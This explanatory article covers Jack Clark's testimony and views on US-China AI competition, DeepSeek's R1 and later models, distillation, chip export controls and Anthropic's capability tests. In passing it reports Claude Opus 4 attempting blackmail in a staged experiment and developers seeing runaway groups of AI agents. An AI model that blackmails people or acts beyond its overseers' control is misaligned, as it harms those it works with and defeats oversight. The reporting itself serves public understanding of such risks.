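# Jack Clark on US-China AI competition, DeepSeek and export controls

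## Who is Jack Clark, and what is his case about AI competition with China?

Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models, and the author of Import AI, a newsletter about AI research. He argues that the United States should build the most capable AI systems before China does, and should restrict sales of advanced chips to China to help it do so. He also argues that building these systems first is not enough if they are unsafe. He made this case on 25 June 2025 in testimony before the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

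### Career and Import AI

Clark, who is British by birth, began his career about two decades ago as a technology journalist. According to *Commissioner — Jack Clark*, a profile by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), he covered supercomputers and neural networks for publications including The Register and BusinessWeek. In 2016 he left journalism for OpenAI, where he became policy director, and a few years later he co-founded Anthropic.

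Import AI is in its tenth year and has more than 100,000 weekly readers. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) called it his main hobby and said he reads research papers until he understands them, summarises each with a note on why it matters, and adds a short piece of fiction. For example, in *Import AI 476* (October 2026), Clark (2026) reported on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a test of 522 questions about what a picture or video implies without showing it, such as whether a bookcase has room for more books. People answered 93.1% correctly, the best American model 53.6%, and two Chinese models about 26%. Clark wrote that the more interesting finding was how much general-purpose models could already do on tasks that many people had expected to need specialised systems.

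The same interest in measurement led him to co-found the AI Index, Stanford University's annual report on AI progress. When he met some of the academics planning it, he found that he had already made the graphs they had in mind, using his own spreadsheet.

Clark was Anthropic's head of policy when he testified. On 11 March 2026, the company created the Anthropic Institute, which studies the risks and social effects of AI, and put Clark in charge of it as Head of Public Benefit, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026). *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026) still gave him that title in September. In its announcement of the institute, Anthropic assigned export controls to the Public Policy team under Sarah Heck, which is separate from Clark's department.

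He also has a large financial interest in the outcome, because rules that hold back Chinese developers protect Anthropic from competitors. Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, put his wealth at an estimated $23.3 billion after Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026. Clark has pledged 80% of his equity to charity, though he can revoke the pledge. His financial interest is a good reason to give more weight to his claims that outsiders can check, though it does not make his argument wrong.

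### DeepSeek, compute and the chip rules

Much of the argument since 2025 has been about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory founded in 2023 and owned by High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer and runs DeepSeek. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips by mid-2022, a stock that only four other Chinese companies could match.

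On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was open-weight, which meant anyone could download, run and modify the trained model. Within a week DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had lost more than $600 billion of market value in a single day. CSIS judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. It found that the technical advances were genuine but that the gain in efficiency fitted existing trends, so it thought the surprise was where the advances came from.

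AI models improve through better algorithms, better training data and more compute, the computing power used to train and run them. CSIS cites estimates from the research institute Epoch AI that available compute has been growing 4.6-fold a year while algorithms have been improving threefold, for a combined rate of nearly fourteenfold. Clark relies on the same regularity when he says that performance grows "somewhat predictably" with the compute and data that companies invest. Compute is the easiest of the three for a government to restrict, because advanced chips are physical goods that very few companies can make, while ideas spread through published papers.

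The United States began restricting chip sales to China in earnest on 7 October 2022. Its export controls, which are rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them, barred China from buying chips that exceeded thresholds for both total processing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast chips pass data to one another. A chip that exceeded only one threshold remained legal. Officials expected Nvidia to need several years to design such a chip, and expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a product from 2017, in the meantime.

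They had overlooked how Nvidia makes its chips. Each one contains tiny fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 chip to lower the interconnect speed below the threshold while keeping the same processing power, and sold it as the A800. The H800, a reduced version of the newer H100, took only minor re-engineering. Both were so close to the originals that Chinese buyers had little reason to smuggle in the originals.

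Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022. It didn't close the gap until October 2023, when new thresholds blocked the A800, the H800 and comparable chips from other makers. During the year in between, Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion, although that total includes some chips with little use in AI. DeepSeek reports that it trained V3, the model it released a month before R1, on H800s. The shock of January 2025 therefore came at least partly from hardware that the first version of the rules had allowed.

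### The two claims of the testimony

The committee called its hearing "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) argued that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI, but that winning is "necessary but not sufficient" because the country also has to get safety right. A long addendum turned these points into policy proposals. Parts of it repeat word for word the submission that Anthropic (2025) had sent to the White House in March, so the testimony is best read as a combination of Clark's reasoning and his company's programme.

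The second claim was less welcome at the hearing. Representative Dusty Johnson said that safety and speed seemed to him to conflict, and asked whether attention to safety might lose the race. Another witness, Thomas Mahnken of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, worried more that the country would overcomplicate matters and go too slowly. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* reported that Clark also called for a federal framework for AI legislation. Without one, he said, an accident or misuse would bring "really, really extreme overregulation." On this view, moderate rules now help protect the industry's speed later, an argument that even someone who cares only about the race could accept.

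### "Powerful AI" and the forecast

By "powerful AI" Clark meant systems well beyond those of 2025. He borrowed an image from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei: "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic's March submission is more exact and gives four properties. Such a system would

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners intellectually across most disciplines;
- use every interface open to a person doing digital work, including text, sound, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet;
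- reason on its own through complex tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and ask for clarification when it needs to;
- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

Clark told the committee that this "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic had been more confident in a web summary of its March submission, where it wrote that it expected such systems to emerge in that period.

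In December 2026, within the period the forecast covers, the forecast looks close to right, though no system clearly meets the whole definition. The evidence is strongest in mathematics and software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, wrote that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics for more than a century. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting, printed in his newsletter *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. He also pointed to viruses that researchers had designed from scratch with AI, and to systems that increasingly run laboratory equipment by themselves, which bears on the fourth property. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls,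 group says* (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The weak spots are breadth and perception. On the visual test above, the model scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%, so it does not yet take in everything a human worker would. In *AI #195*, Zvi (2026) thought in mid-November that AI capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

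Clark told the IMF audience that "the singularity is here", meaning that AI has begun to speed up science and technology as a whole. This claim about pace does not imply that all four properties are in place. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gave odds of at least 60% that AI would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That later date does not count against the 2025 forecast, because the definition of powerful AI does not include this ability.

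The forecast also explains the urgency of his case on China. If the decisive systems are eighteen months away, a temporary shortage of chips could determine who builds them first. A lead of a few months would hardly matter if they were twenty years away, and China would have time to build its own chip industry.

### Why Clark wants the United States to win

Clark began this part of the testimony by saying that he was an immigrant who had become an American citizen because he believed in democracy and free expression. His argument has the following steps.

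1. AI systems reflect the societies that build them.
2. In an authoritarian country this holds whatever the people building the systems personally want. The result will be "inescapably intertwined and imbued with authoritarianism".
3. AI built in democracies will lead to better technology for all of humanity.
4. Powerful AI may be only a year or two away, and either the United States or China will lead in it.
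5. The United States must therefore take decisive action to prevail.

Clark states the first three premises outright. The fourth is partly implied, since his testimony describes a contest between two countries and says little about democratic allies. The argument depends most on the second premise, which is not an accusation against Chinese researchers and so cannot be answered by pointing to their good intentions. Clark does not say in this passage whether authoritarianism gets in through censorship law, training data or the state's power to take over a finished system. His evidence, given later in the testimony, is that DeepSeek's models lean towards the party's positions.

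Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, makes a rival version of the argument in a September 2026 blog post, translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). Liu fears a future in which a few technology companies keep the best AI for a tiny minority. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and especially does not want Anthropic to control it. This is a worry about the company that owns the model, rather than the government its developer lives under, which is Clark's concern. Yet in the same post Liu cuts short a thought about communism for fear that censors will block it, which is the sort of pressure Clark's second premise describes.

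### A proliferation problem as well as a race

Clark told the committee that AI is a proliferation problem as much as one of great-power competition. Proliferation, a term familiar from nuclear weapons, is the spread of a dangerous technology, and each new holder adds risk regardless of who gets it first.

He gave two reasons. The first is misuse, because a model that becomes good at science also becomes good at its dangerous parts, much as a good biologist could make a biological weapon. Clark said that testing and controls reduce this risk in Anthropic's models, and that DeepSeek's models carry it without such safeguards. The second is accident, where a system does something its creators never intended, as when Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in a staged experiment. He said of this second danger that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China".

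The word fits misuse better than accidents. An accident could happen without any spread, to the single developer that wins the race, as easily in California as in Hangzhou. The risk of accidents is why winning is not enough. If misuse were the only danger, it would mostly give the United States another reason to keep others from getting powerful systems.

### The programme

Clark's first recommendation, which follows from both lines of thought, is to keep and strengthen the export controls on advanced chips and close the loopholes that Chinese buyers have used. He presented this to the committee as a way to control the proliferation of powerful AI as well as to stay ahead.

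He also asked Congress to fund testing at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body within the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models. He wanted the tests to cover national security dangers and stranger behaviour such as the blackmail, and the security tests to be kept private so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Anthropic already had a voluntary testing agreement with NIST, dating from August 2024, under which the company alone decides whether to release a model.

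Clark thinks the government should use far more AI, above all in the intelligence agencies. He proposed that it identify every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to that work. He also wanted agencies to approve whole families of models at once instead of each new version, and to buy directly from AI companies, because intermediaries add between 4 and 24 months. Anthropic stood to gain from this, since it was already supplying intelligence agencies with a version of Claude built for them.

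The last resource was electricity, in which Clark thought China had the edge. "China is building tons of nuclear plants," he told Semafor in *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), adding that American companies could build some data centres abroad but should build most at home. The testimony called for 50 gigawatts of net new US generating capacity by 2027. Anthropic had already proposed the same figure in its March submission to the White House. The online summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy*, puts that at about 4% of the entire American grid's capacity. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, would take about five gigawatts by 2027. A month after the hearing, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) moved the date for the 50 gigawatts to 2028, estimating that the American AI sector would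 need at least that much by then.

The Trump administration took up much of this in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the plan's support for infrastructure, federal adoption and safety testing, but said that strict export controls were still missing.

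## What did Clark conclude from DeepSeek's 2025 models?

In January 2025, Clark wrote that the release of DeepSeek's R1 had guaranteed the spread of reasoning models. By the spring he was saying that people had made too much of DeepSeek, which he placed at least six months behind the leading American laboratories. These conclusions can both be true, because a company can spread a method without leading the field.

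### How DeepSeek made R1

In *Import AI 397*, Clark analysed R1 on 27 January 2025, a week after its release. He was struck by how simple the recipe was for anyone who already had a strong model. DeepSeek had V3, a model with 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes what the company did with it.

They began with an experiment, R1-Zero. They gave V3's base version problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program could check, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model answered each question 16 times. It earned a reward for a correct answer and another for setting out its reasoning in the right format, but nobody showed it how to reason. The algorithm then scored each answer against the rest of its group:

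advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and the format is always correct, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. An older method needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. DeepSeek used the group average instead, which saved the computing power a second model would need.

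During this training R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer, with more checking and more attempts at alternative solutions. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3's base version and took four further steps:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which R1-Zero had drafted and V3 and human annotators had cleaned up.
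2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the result, kept the correct and readable ones, added other material, and fine-tuned V3 on the resulting set of about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

DeepSeek then used the 800,000 examples again to fine-tune smaller open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family, with no reinforcement learning. Training one model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 72.6% on AIME 2024, and a Llama model with 70 billion reached 70.0%. R1 scored 79.8%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason step by step as R1 does, scored 9.3%.

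The company also trained a Qwen model of the same size directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, but it scored only 47.0%. Training a small model to imitate a good reasoning model worked better than having it learn to reason from scratch, and cost far less.

Clark thought the most underrated part of the release was that 800,000 samples could turn almost any capable model into a reasoning model. If anything, he overstated the reasoning data needed, because only about 600,000 of the samples were reasoning problems, nearly all in mathematics and code. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.

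### What the 800,000 samples meant for control

Until then, people who wanted to control advanced AI had mostly thought about its physical inputs, such as chips and electricity. Clark argued that they would now also have to control the platforms that serve the models, because a rival who collects enough chains of thought from a website can train on them. OpenAI had already made them harder to collect by hiding its models' chains of thought. But anyone could download R1 and generate as many samples as they liked, so Clark wrote that "all these forms of control have become moot". DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method. Clark called the result a "one-way ratchet" for AI capabilities worldwide.

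Clark (2025) returned to the claim on 10 February in *Import AI 399*, reporting that the startup Prime Intellect had used R1 to generate SYNTHETIC-1, a free dataset of 1.4 million reasoning examples, more than half of them in mathematics. One company's open model was producing data to train other models, which could then spread further. Clark saw this as a self-reinforcing development cycle and told readers to expect things to speed up.

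The same issue covered s1, a reasoning model from Stanford University and three other institutions. The researchers started with about 59,000 questions, removed those that two Qwen models could already answer, and chose 1,000 of the remainder for variety and length of reasoning. Training a Qwen model on these took about seven hours on a single H100 chip. s1 was much better than the original Qwen model at mathematics and science, though well short of R1. The researchers got the chains of thought they needed for training from Google's Gemini, a closed American service, so s1 also weakens the idea that R1 was the decisive leak.

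Others saw the method spread just as quickly. On 19 February, Lambert and Brand wrote in *The latest open artifacts (#7)* (2025) that "tons" of datasets made with R1 were appearing. By May, several groups had trained small models on verified chains of thought from R1, according to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that Alibaba followed DeepSeek's recipe for its larger Qwen 3 models, and that the phone maker Xiaomi did so for its MiMo model.

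Clark was right about the spread, but "moot" went too far. Distillation brings a student model closer to its teacher but not past it. Every distilled model DeepSeek released scored below R1 on all five reasoning tests they had in common, and Guo and colleagues themselves wrote that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning, both of which take compute. R1's release also gave away only R1's outputs, and the owners of later closed models can still protect theirs. Anthropic evidently still thinks such outputs are worth protecting. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that the company complained in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were catching up quickly through unauthorised distillation.

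DeepSeek may have benefited from distillation too. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, mentioned rumours that it had trained R1 on chains of thought from OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model. The company says that it trained V3's base version on ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models but it did not add such text deliberately. It also tried reinforcement learning on a small Qwen mathematics model that Alibaba had released a month before o1, so the model's training data could not have included o1's reasoning. The resulting model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, while Alibaba's own tuned version scored 7.9%. The method therefore works without o1's chains of thought, though this doesn't settle whether DeepSeek used any to train R1. If it did, R1's scores overstate what the company could have achieved alone.

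### DeepSeek's rank

Clark gave his lower estimate of DeepSeek at the Hill and Valley Forum in spring 2025. According to Benzinga's *Jeff Bezos‑Backed Anthropic Co‑Founder Says DeepSeek Hype Is 'Overblown'*, he called the hype "perhaps a bit overblown" and put the company "six to eight months behind" the American frontier, mainly because it lacked compute. Anthropic had run national security tests on the model and found it well behind Claude. He thought DeepSeek was worth tracking but not yet a worry for the Pentagon.

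A company in that position can still change what everyone else is able to do. R1 was useful for training other models because it was strong and free to download, even if it was not the best reasoning model in the world.

The January essay also discussed DeepSeek's rank, which impressed Clark more. He wrote that R1 broadly matched o1 on a range of reasoning tasks and cast doubt on the idea of a significant Western lead. That was fair in mathematics, where DeepSeek reports 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on AIME 2024. On the 2025 competition, whose questions R1 could not have seen in training, R1 solved 75% and o1 solved 80%. By spring, Clark was relying on Anthropic's tests of hacking, biology and AI research, on which R1 looked weaker.

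### Anthropic's tests of R1 and R1-0528

Clark gave Congress the details in an addendum to his June testimony. They cover the original R1 and R1-0528, an update from late May 2025.

| Test | R1 | R1-0528 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten difficult hacking challenges | No better than about 80% on any of them | 100% on three of them | Claude Sonnet 3.6 did better than R1-0528 on six of the ten |
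| Median speedup of another model's training | 0.4% | 8.5% | Claude Sonnet 3.6: 26.25%; Claude Opus 4: 200%; skilled human: 400% |
| Designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, out of 100 | About 17 | About 22 | Claude Sonnet 3.7: about 50; Claude Sonnet 4: over 80 |
| Refusals on 24 bioweapons questions | Not given | 4 | Two Claude 4 models: 13 and 12 |

In the hacking challenges, a model has to find and exploit a software flaw in a controlled environment. R1-0528 made its clearest progress on these challenges, though it still solved them about 20% less often than Claude Sonnet 4. In the speedup test, a model writes code to speed up another language model's training.

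Clark concluded from these and other tests that both versions of R1 were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. The original R1 was roughly level with Claude Sonnet 3.5, which Anthropic had released in June 2024. The gap varied widely between tests. In the speedup test, R1-0528 fell far short of Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was already seven months old. On the hardest questions of one bioweapons evaluation, R1 beat the newest Claude models, and all of them beat human experts. Clark called this an interesting exception and gave no scores for it. It deserves more attention, because expert-level help with biological weapons is one of the dangers he fears most.

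The refusal figures come from only 24 questions. If R1-0528 and Claude were equally likely to refuse, a gap as large as 4 refusals against 12 would still occur only about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real. But it is a difference of degree, because the Claude 4 models answered about half of the questions. A member of the committee later overstated Anthropic's own result when she wrote that American models such as Claude "consistently refuse" these requests.

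Anthropic also had R1-0528 moderate online content with very few instructions. The model's ratings followed known Chinese Communist Party restrictions. Both versions of R1 were also harsher on posts that criticised human rights abuses by other governments, including Saudi Arabia, India and the United States. These results support Clark's claim that AI takes on the politics of the country that builds it, and suggest a bias in favour of governments in general as well as Beijing. The testimony gives no figures for the size of the effect.

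All of this comes from a competitor of DeepSeek that kept its test questions private and compared R1 mostly with its own products. Keeping the questions private guards against training to the test, and R1-0528 had looked close to the frontier on some public tests, but it also means outsiders can't check the scores. The overall ranking has better support than the individual scores, because CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones in an evaluation that NIST announced later in 2025.

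In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to the committee on 10 September, Clark (2025) stated that the R1 models had no capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks". R1 answered dangerous questions rather than refusing, but in Anthropic's judgement its answers did not yet add a new kind of threat. The concern is about a more capable later model that answers such questions just as readily.

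### The lag from 2025 to 2026

In the same written answers, Clark gave his most quoted estimate, that R1 "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. He did not explain the 18-month figure. "Temporarily" implies that the lead then grew again, but his other estimates suggest that it stayed small. In the same document, he put R1-0528, released four months after R1, about six months behind as well. In July 2025, in *Import AI 421*, he had also placed Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, "a few months behind the US frontier".

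He also told the committee that DeepSeek had released no major model since R1, probably because it lacked compute. DeepSeek (2025) lists a V3.1 release on 21 August, three weeks before he wrote, though he may not have counted it as major. The next full generation, V4, came out on 24 April 2026. In *DeepSeek's latest model underwhelms* (2026), Trivium China judged that V4 clearly trailed the American leaders and might not even be the best model in China.

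CAISI (2026) put V4's lag at about eight months. It estimated a single ability level for each of 35 models from their results on 16 benchmarks, using a technique that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ converts any number into a probability. CAISI then put ability on a scale where 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4 scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task where V4 has an even chance, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93% of the time. To turn this into months, CAISI looked for the American model closest to V4 in ability, which was GPT-5, then about eight months old.

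DeepSeek itself estimated a lag of three to six months. Horowitz noted in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that the company admitted V4 fell short of GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. CAISI calculated that V4 would be only about two months behind if judged by the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report.

Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 does well on familiar ones. On one set of competition mathematics problems, it scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. It does much worse on tasks that its developers could not have prepared for. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of abstract puzzles, also private, they scored 46% and 79%. CAISI's estimate is the most reliable of the three because it committed to its tests before seeing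 the results and published its method, although it belongs to a government that is competing with China.

Stanford's AI Index for 2026 reported a much narrower gap, but measured it in scores rather than months. The two measures can easily differ, because models that both score close to 100% can be only a few points apart even if the weaker one took most of a year to get there.

Anthropic and CAISI used different tests, so these figures don't show that the gap grew from six months in 2025 to eight in 2026. In CAISI's data, the best Chinese models have stayed roughly eight months behind, which means they have been improving about as fast as the American ones.

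DeepSeek is also no longer a good stand-in for China as a whole. In July 2026, Zimmermann (2026) wrote in *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* that Moonshot was quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) described major Chinese advances that were putting pressure on American companies.

DeepSeek responded with V4.1-Flash on 10 September. According to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026), the company said the model beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that DeepSeek released an update on 17 October and described it as faster and stronger on benchmarks. These are the company's own results,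 and its choice of tests had made V4 look about six months more advanced than CAISI found it was.

A week after that update, Clark gave a new estimate, without tying it to a particular model. He said in an interview that Chinese models were six months to a year behind, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic联合创始人：中国AI落后西方半年 他们的模型太蠢了* (2026). CAISI's eight months falls within that range, but none of the measurements above comes close to a full year. He added that the models were still too stupid (in the report's Chinese wording) to form the runaway groups of AI agents that Western developers had already seen. He said China would face the same risks in a few more months.

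## Why does Clark support chip export controls, and does the evidence bear him out?

Clark supports export controls because he thinks a shortage of compute is the main thing holding Chinese laboratories back. The evidence since 2025 mostly supports his view of the shortage, but it gives less support to his hope that withholding chips will also keep dangerous abilities from spreading. His own newsletter has reported signs that the shortage is pushing Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to improve.

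### DeepSeek as evidence

In his written answers of September 2025, Clark used DeepSeek as his main example. He thought it had probably bought the H800s used for R1 before the October 2023 rules stopped their sale. After that it had to look elsewhere, and press reports said it had tried to train its next model on Huawei chips, failed, and delayed the release. Clark took this as a sign that the controls were working.

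Clark gave another reason in his June testimony, warning that without strong controls the data centres that train frontier models could move abroad, as solar panel and battery manufacturing had. He noted that the American share of world chip production had fallen from 40% in 1990 to 12%. The analogy with manufacturing is weak, because a ban on selling chips to China would not have kept those factories in America.

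### Liang's "four times"

Clark cited a figure from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, in two ways. In one answer, he said Chinese laboratories needed up to four times as much computing power to match American ones. In another, he said Liang had admitted that DeepSeek "operates at a 4x compute disadvantage" and that its main constraint was limited access to high-end chips. The first is about how efficiently a laboratory uses its chips, while the second sounds as if DeepSeek had a quarter as many chips as American laboratories.

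Only the first matches the interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translated. Liang estimated that the best Chinese laboratories needed twice the compute because their model designs and training methods were worse, and twice as much again because they learned less from the same data, making four times as much in total. He was describing a gap in technique, which research can close, and he said DeepSeek was trying to close it. The interview dates from July 2024, before V3 and R1, not from "earlier this year" as Clark wrote.

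Clark could have made his point without the number, because Liang said in the same interview that DeepSeek had never lacked money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

Liang seems to have gone further since. Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, reported on the minutes of a 2026 investor meeting at which Liang attributed every difference between the two countries in talent, models and applications to compute. According to the minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them delivered in the previous two months. Neither Liang nor the company has confirmed the minutes, and a founder raising money for chips has a reason to blame a lack of them.

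By then DeepSeek also had a money problem, which lifting the export controls would not have solved. It had just raised more than $7 billion, but Liang reportedly said that it could not afford to train a model as large as today's largest even if it spent all of that on compute.

### Amodei's version of the argument

Anthropic's chief executive had already answered the claim that R1 proved the controls a failure. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), argued that DeepSeek made them more important. His reasoning went as follows:

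1. The cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year, by his guess. He put V3 about a factor of two behind the American models of a year earlier, so on the existing trend it should have cost about eight times less to train than they did. V3 was therefore no break with the trend.
2. Companies spend such savings on better models instead of buying fewer chips. American laboratories can use DeepSeek's published ideas as well, and with more chips they can take them further.
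3. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, roughly the cost of the 50,000 chips that DeepSeek reportedly had, but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.
5. Well-enforced controls can therefore keep China from getting millions of chips. The United States and its allies would then have such systems to themselves for a time, and could use them to build better ones and make the lead last.

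Amodei and Clark disagreed about how much the controls had affected DeepSeek. In January, Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's resources were not far short of those of American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. In September, Clark described DeepSeek as held back by a lack of chips. Both may have been right when they wrote, since Amodei expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centres.

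Anthropic's filing for its stock market flotation shows its commercial interest. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the company listed as a business risk that rivals in less regulated regions could innovate and grow faster. A Chinese expert quoted in the state-run Global Times (*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026) thought commercial interest explained the company's whole position. But Anthropic has also attacked the sales of one of its backers. *Davos 2026* (eWeek, 2026) points out that Amodei condemned Nvidia's exports at Davos two months after Nvidia and Microsoft announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

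### The H20

Clark's main example was the H20, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Nvidia kept the chip's processing power low to comply with the limit in the export rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful than the H200, Nvidia's best chip of the same generation. But the H20 has very fast memory, which matters a great deal for inference.

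A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, the chip has to fetch the parameters it needs from memory, along with stored calculations about the text so far. It does only a little arithmetic on each number it fetches, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory. For a single user, this sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

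If each token requires 50 gigabytes of data, a chip that reads 4,000 gigabytes a second cannot generate more than 80 tokens a second, however fast it does arithmetic. A chip serving many users can share the parameters among them, but it must still read each user's stored text separately. Reasoning models add to the load because their chains of thought are long. Inference has also become part of training. For example, DeepSeek had R1-Zero write 16 answers to every question.

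Clark told the committee that the H20 was about twice as fast at inference as Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 20% faster than the H100, which the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Both figures came from a social media post by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. He then claimed that H20s would let Chinese developers train and deploy the best models "in weeks rather than years". Inference figures cannot support a claim about training, and Amodei had described the H20 as less efficient for training.

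His evidence of demand is better. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $16 billion of H20s in the first quarter of 2025, which suggests they did not see Huawei's chips as an adequate substitute. Clark expected the H20s to help China catch up and to run Chinese AI services around the world.

He thought the timing made this worse, because he expected very powerful AI to emerge in 2026 or 2027. A Brookings analysis disputes the urgency, arguing that looser rules may be right if superintelligence is not imminent. Anthropic has since extended the period it considers critical. In September 2026, according to Global Times, Amodei wrote that the next three to five years would matter most, which gives Huawei until about 2030 to catch up.

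### Smuggling, enforcement and model weights

Clark also wanted the government to act against smuggling through third countries. He cited a Singapore case involving $390 million of servers, which he said were meant for DeepSeek. He backed a budget of $303 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls. He said the agency would also need the money to verify future agreements.

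The Megaspeed case suggests Clark was right to worry about enforcement. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese customers, and investigators suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024. In November 2026 the treasury secretary was still complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

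In June 2025 Clark also asked for export limits on "certain model weights", the parameters of a trained model. Anyone who obtains them has the model without paying to train it. On 12 June 2026 the government used this kind of power on his own company, placing Anthropic's two most capable models under export controls. It was the first time the government had treated a frontier model itself as a controlled item, according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that an official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about its new Fable 5 model. The government later removed the controls.

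### Does scarcity help Huawei?

Critics say the controls have given China a reason to make its own chips. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that handing Huawei the whole Chinese market amounted to "a huge subsidy for their R&D", as quoted in Consensus Drift's *Does the Trump Administration's H20 Decision Hold Water?*. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* argues that the 2022 rules greatly sped up China's drive for self-reliance. The newsletter China AI Dispatch puts the domestic share of China's AI chips at 41% in 2025, up from low single digits a year earlier.

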